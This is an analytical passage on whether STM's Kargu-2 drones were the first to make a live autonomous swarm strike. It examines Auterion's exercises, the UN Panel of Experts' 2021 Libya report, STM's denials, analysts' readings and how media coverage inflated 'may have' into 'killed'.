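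The most serious challenge to STM's claim comes from a large US Army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. Soldiers there flew 20 Kestrel quadcopters as a swarm with Auterion's software, according to *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025). Kirkendall, who works for Auterion, describes a "simulated engagement" in which an operator marked four light vehicles and the drones attacked them without further input. But he also writes that the company "delivered live-fire effects" during the exercise. If that means the drones carried exploding warheads, Auterion beat STM by six months.

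Other sources confirm only part of this. Bannister (2025), an army photographer, recorded a Kestrel swarm demonstration on 6 November at a school for non-commissioned officers, but his caption doesn't give the number of drones or mention warheads. Rozouvan's article for Janes, *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, repeats the figure of 20 from the company's announcement.

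The 20 Kestrels in Hawaii probably did not carry live warheads. In January 2026 Auterion presented the three-drone test in Florida as the first strike of its kind by any company, and said the test completed its earlier work by "proving the lethal finish". It would have had little reason to say this if the drones in Hawaii had already made a live attack.

The same argument applies to a demonstration in Munich in December 2025, in which Auterion's software controlled eight loitering munitions and two surveillance drones. The company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Rozouvan that all the munitions "were using payloads", which Inside Unmanned Systems changed to "live payloads". A payload can be an inert weight or a camera, so Meier's remark does not show that anything exploded.

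STM's claim would be false if a swarm drone's warhead exploded in the Hawaii exercise. It would also be false if any other country's exercise had included an earlier live-ammunition swarm attack, even with far fewer drones, because STM's formal wording sets no minimum number. Armies don't publicise everything they do in exercises, so failing to find an earlier attack in public sources doesn't prove that there wasn't one. The claim would also fail if the Kargus at EFES did not coordinate with each other.

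## What the UN report on Libya says about the Kargu-2

In March 2021 UN investigators reported that lethal autonomous weapon systems had pursued retreating troops in Libya, and gave the Kargu-2 as their example. Their report is good evidence that Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the UN arms embargo. It is weaker evidence that a Kargu chose a human target by itself, because the investigators described no individual attack and did not explain how they knew what the drones' operators had done. Their account of the fighting does not mention a swarm.

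### From the fighting to the headlines

Khalifa Haftar, a general based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and the fighting had reached a stalemate by the end of that year. Turkey backed the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in the capital with frigates, air-defence guns, military advisers and drones. On 27 March 2020 the government's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced a counter-offensive. His forces retook the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June.

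The UN Panel of Experts on Libya investigates breaches of the embargo for the Security Council. Its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, dated 8 March 2021, covers these months. The report names the Kargu-2 in one sentence of its account of the fighting, lists it in a table of arms transfers and gives it a one-page annex.

The headlines came almost three months later, after the writers Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling had drawn attention to the passage. On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) stated as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. On 1 June, an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public (2021) announced the "wartime debut" of such a weapon but noted that the Panel had not explicitly said the weapon had killed anyone. Two days later,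 bne IntelliNews published *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021).

The Panel wrote only that the pursuit came after 27 March 2020, the day Serraj announced the offensive. Its table gives 27 May as the date on which it identified the Kargu-2. Troops may have used the drone before then, but no date, place or number of drones is publicly known for any Kargu attack in Libya. Many of the stories about the attack nevertheless date it to March 2020, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates it to 27 March.

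### What the Panel wrote

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" lethal autonomous weapon systems had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The unmanned combat aerial vehicles were larger drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB-2, which a crew flies by remote control. The Panel gave the STM Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems and also mentioned "other loitering munitions".

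The Panel believed that weapons it classed as autonomous had attacked Haftar's forces. Although it used "or" when describing which drones hunted the retreating troops, it wrote in paragraph 64 that both the remotely piloted drones and the autonomous systems had continually harassed them. But it did not write that any attack took place without an operator, and the phrase "such as" does not establish how much of the fighting the Kargu did.

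The Panel made its claim about autonomy in the next sentence of paragraph 63. It described these weapons as set up to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That description could fit a Kargu that flies to stored coordinates, follows a target its operator has already picked, or searches an area by itself.

A drone chooses its own target only if it is sent to search for one, rather than to stored coordinates. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant a search, and stored coordinates would be of little use against a moving convoy. But a drone that does not *require* a data link may still have one, and its operator may be using it. The Panel described how the weapons were set up, so readers have to infer how they were used.

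### Whose casualties?

The "significant casualties" that the Panel reported in paragraph 64 were air-defence systems, perhaps along with their crews, although several readers took them to be soldiers. The previous sentence ends with Haftar's Pantsir S-1 systems, which are vehicles armed with anti-aircraft missiles, and the Panel continued: "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". That role fits a Pantsir, which can track aircraft with cameras instead of radar, but not an infantryman.

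The Verge missed this in an article of 3 June 2021, which said that harassment by drones had caused the casualties among Haftar's forces. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the article together with the Panel's paragraphs, so readers can easily see the mismatch. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) goes further, saying that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 contributed to the casualties.

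Drone attacks on retreating troops probably killed people, but the Panel did not attribute any deaths to a Kargu. Haftar's forces were also under fire from howitzers and rocket launchers.

Another possibility is that the sentence about programming was not mainly about the Kargu. The Panel's table of transfers to the government side also lists an Israeli-designed Harpy, identified in April 2020. The Harpy is a loitering munition from the 1980s, designed to destroy air-defence systems like the Pantsir. It circles for hours, searches for their radar signals and dives on any it finds. Few people would dispute that it can attack without a data link. This explanation is incomplete, because a Harpy cannot track a Pantsir whose radar is off, and the Panel chose the Kargu-2 as its example. But the Panel put very different machines under one label, so its description may not apply to all of them.

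### What the account rests on

The Panel gave its sources for the whole account of the fighting in a single footnote, which lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank studies, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The footnote does not show who, if anyone, told the Panel how the Kargus were programmed. Someone who posted a photograph of wreckage could not have known this, unlike a member of the launching crew.

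Annex 30 is an infographic whose title, "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", does not include the word "autonomous". The Panel introduced its infographics as evidence of the major embargo violations, so the annex is part of its case that the drone was in Libya and that Turkey was responsible for sending it. Photographs or wreckage can support that case well, but they would be weak evidence of whether a person had chosen the target.

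The Panel gave stronger evidence for another claim in the report. To prove that the freighter *Bana* had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli in January 2020, it used ship-tracking data, written testimony from three crew members and photographs of howitzers on board. It cited nothing comparable in the text for its claim about how the Kargu-2 was programmed. This is understandable, because the Panel's job was to trace weapons, and the embargo applied to a Kargu whether or not it was operating autonomously.

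The French military site Theatrum Belli made a similar objection in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* ("Did an autonomous suicide drone kill on its own initiative in Libya"). It argued that the Panel had gathered most of its evidence from a distance and could hardly claim the drones were fully autonomous without intercepting their radio traffic. The Panel did visit Libya, but only in late November 2020, months after the retreat. However, it could have learned whether the drones were autonomous without interception, since one of its confidential sources could have been close to the operators.

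### How analysts read it

Kallenborn, a drone-warfare analyst affiliated with George Mason University, made the case for an autonomous attack most strongly. He titled his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* and answered "Quite possibly". He told The Verge that the Panel's report "heavily implies" that machine learning was used in the attack. But he claimed less than many of the headlines that drew on his article. "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people," he told George Mason University, "but we know the weapon can."

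Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 was "open to being used in an autonomous way" but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that the long-range missiles and howitzers in the same battle made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. He and Kallenborn both thought the drone could attack autonomously, and neither claimed to know that it had, though Kallenborn thought it more likely. Their views were closer than the contrast in The Verge suggests.

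*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, questioned what the Kargu could do. Defense One (2021) carried the same text in June. If the Kargu could carry out every step of an attack and tell targets apart by details such as facial features, as STM claimed, it would meet most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon system. If it only locked onto an object in the video and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. The commentator guessed that the drone fell somewhere in between, and could probably distinguish a person from a car but could not set priorities or adapt its tactics.

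This is the most useful of the three readings because it explains why more evidence from the battlefield might not have settled the argument. An autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one, and even taking a captured drone apart may not show what it can do. But UNIDIR's commentator also simplified the event to a strike by Kargu-2s on a retreating column. The Panel had described a pursuit by several kinds of weapon and had not identified a particular strike.

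Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the debate about a first death focused on the wrong question. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that a commander could lawfully let such a drone work offline in an area without civilians. He was more worried about using such drones against retreating soldiers, because the law forbids attacks on those who are unconscious, too badly hurt to fight or trying to surrender, and he doubted that image-recognition software could reliably identify them.

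### STM's denial and its advertising

STM rejected the story in June 2021. Özgür Güleryüz, the firm's head, told Nikkei Asia that an attack depended on "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator could still call it off before the drone struck. According to the EurAsian Times, which relayed the interview, he said the Kargu used autonomous technology only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He said of anything beyond that, "we are not there yet". Shephard Media also reported the denial, in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

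Güleryüz conceded that the Kargu-2 can fly to an area and tell a person from a vehicle, which is much of what a drone needs to attack on its own. By his account, it does not attack unless an operator presses a button, but outsiders cannot check whether the software could work without that step.

STM had been less reserved in its advertising. It put the word "autonomous" in the web address of the Kargu's product page and wrote that machine-learning software on board let the drone "effectively respond against stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". That wording is vague, since a drone can respond to a target that a person has picked. In STM's promotional film of August 2020, an operator selects the target before the drone makes its final dive, which is consistent with the denial. The semi-autonomous mode that The War Zone had described two months earlier, in which the drone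 itself finds targets, is much less consistent with it.

Güleryüz had said the technology was not ready yet, but İsmail Demir, Turkey's procurement chief at the time, seemed to say that Turkey had it and chose not to use it. "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He added that the Turkish armed forces had clear procedures for the final order and never attacked a target they had not fully identified.

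Demir's assurance also covers only Turkish troops. The Panel did not specify who launched the Kargus, and journalists' accounts differ. CNET wrote that Turkey had deployed the drone, while Trimble, in Aviation Week, wrote that Libyan government forces had operated it. If Libyans approved the attacks, or if the drones did not need their approval, Turkish procedures may not have applied.

In the remarks quoted, neither man disputed that the Kargu had been in Libya. Both had reason to play down its autonomy in 2021, when Turkey was accused of breaking an embargo. STM, however, had reason to emphasize that autonomy when looking for buyers. UNIDIR's commentator did not trust either kind of statement. According to STM, by May 2026 Güleryüz was calling the swarm's attack fully autonomous, although a person apparently still gave the order.

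### How "may have" became "killed"

Some of the distortion came from incomplete quotations. CNET, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the key sentence of paragraph 63 but left out "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" without marking the gap. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cut the same words in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, but marked the cut with an ellipsis. Both cuts made it appear that autonomous weapons did all the hunting. Al-Monitor's coverage at the time quoted the sentence in full and noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed.

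Other writers added details. A column in The Daily Star, *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, said the Panel had described drones programmed in "autonomous mode", a phrase that is not in paragraphs 63 and 64. In May 2022, Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* referred to a "highly efficient autonomous mode" and described a single soldier instead of retreating forces. It said the incident had made the drone famous, and reported STM's claim that at least 20 countries were interested in buying it. After an arms fair in South Africa that September, Military Africa wrote that the drone had "hunted down" and killed a human target without instructions. None of these articles offered new evidence from Libya.

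No widely known later finding seems to settle what a Kargu did in 2020, and the AI Incident Database still uses the word "allegedly". Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) notes that the Panel again found Türkiye in breach of the embargo between October 2024 and February 2026. That supports the claim that Türkiye delivered arms to Libya, but it isn't evidence of how a Kargu was used in 2020.

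### Where the swarm came in

Nothing in paragraphs 63 and 64 points to a swarm. The Panel wrote of weapons in the plural, but gave no number and did not mention drones exchanging information. It called remotely piloted drones and loitering munitions a "highly effective combination", but people at separate control stations could have coordinated them. The only data link it discussed connects the operator to the munition. In June 2020, when the retreat from Tripoli was largely over, STM said full swarming was still 12 to 18 months away. Someone may have tried an early version in Libya, but there is no known evidence of it.

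Choosing a target and coordinating with other drones are separate abilities, and a weapon can have either one without the other.

| | A person chooses the target | The drone chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The drones do not share information** | A Kargu that an operator steers by video | A Harpy, or a Kargu-2 as the Panel seems to have understood it |
| **The drones share information** | The Ukrainian groups of 2025, which decided among themselves who would attack first | The swarm that STM advertises in 2026 |

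To attack a truck autonomously, a Kargu needs a camera and software that recognises trucks, but neither helps it divide up the work with other drones. Proof of an autonomous attack in Libya would therefore not have shown that 20 Kargus could fly as a swarm, and a successful swarm flight would not show that the drones chose their own targets.

The two stories merged anyway, mostly because they were told side by side. In June 2020, Daily Alert had already written that the Kargu had benefited from field use "as part of a swarm". A year later, the newsletter item *Deadly Drones Act Alone* illustrated the Libyan story with a group of drones flying over a field. Its text was too cautious, since it said the Panel had not specified whether the drones attacked anyone. In May 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* cited the Kargu-2's deployment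 in Libya and, a few lines later, mentioned cheap drones with "autonomous swarming capabilities".

None of these three texts states that a Kargu swarm hunted people in Libya, but a hurried reader could easily get that impression. The word "autonomous" makes the mistake easier because writers use it both for a drone that picks its own target and for one that only keeps its place in a formation.
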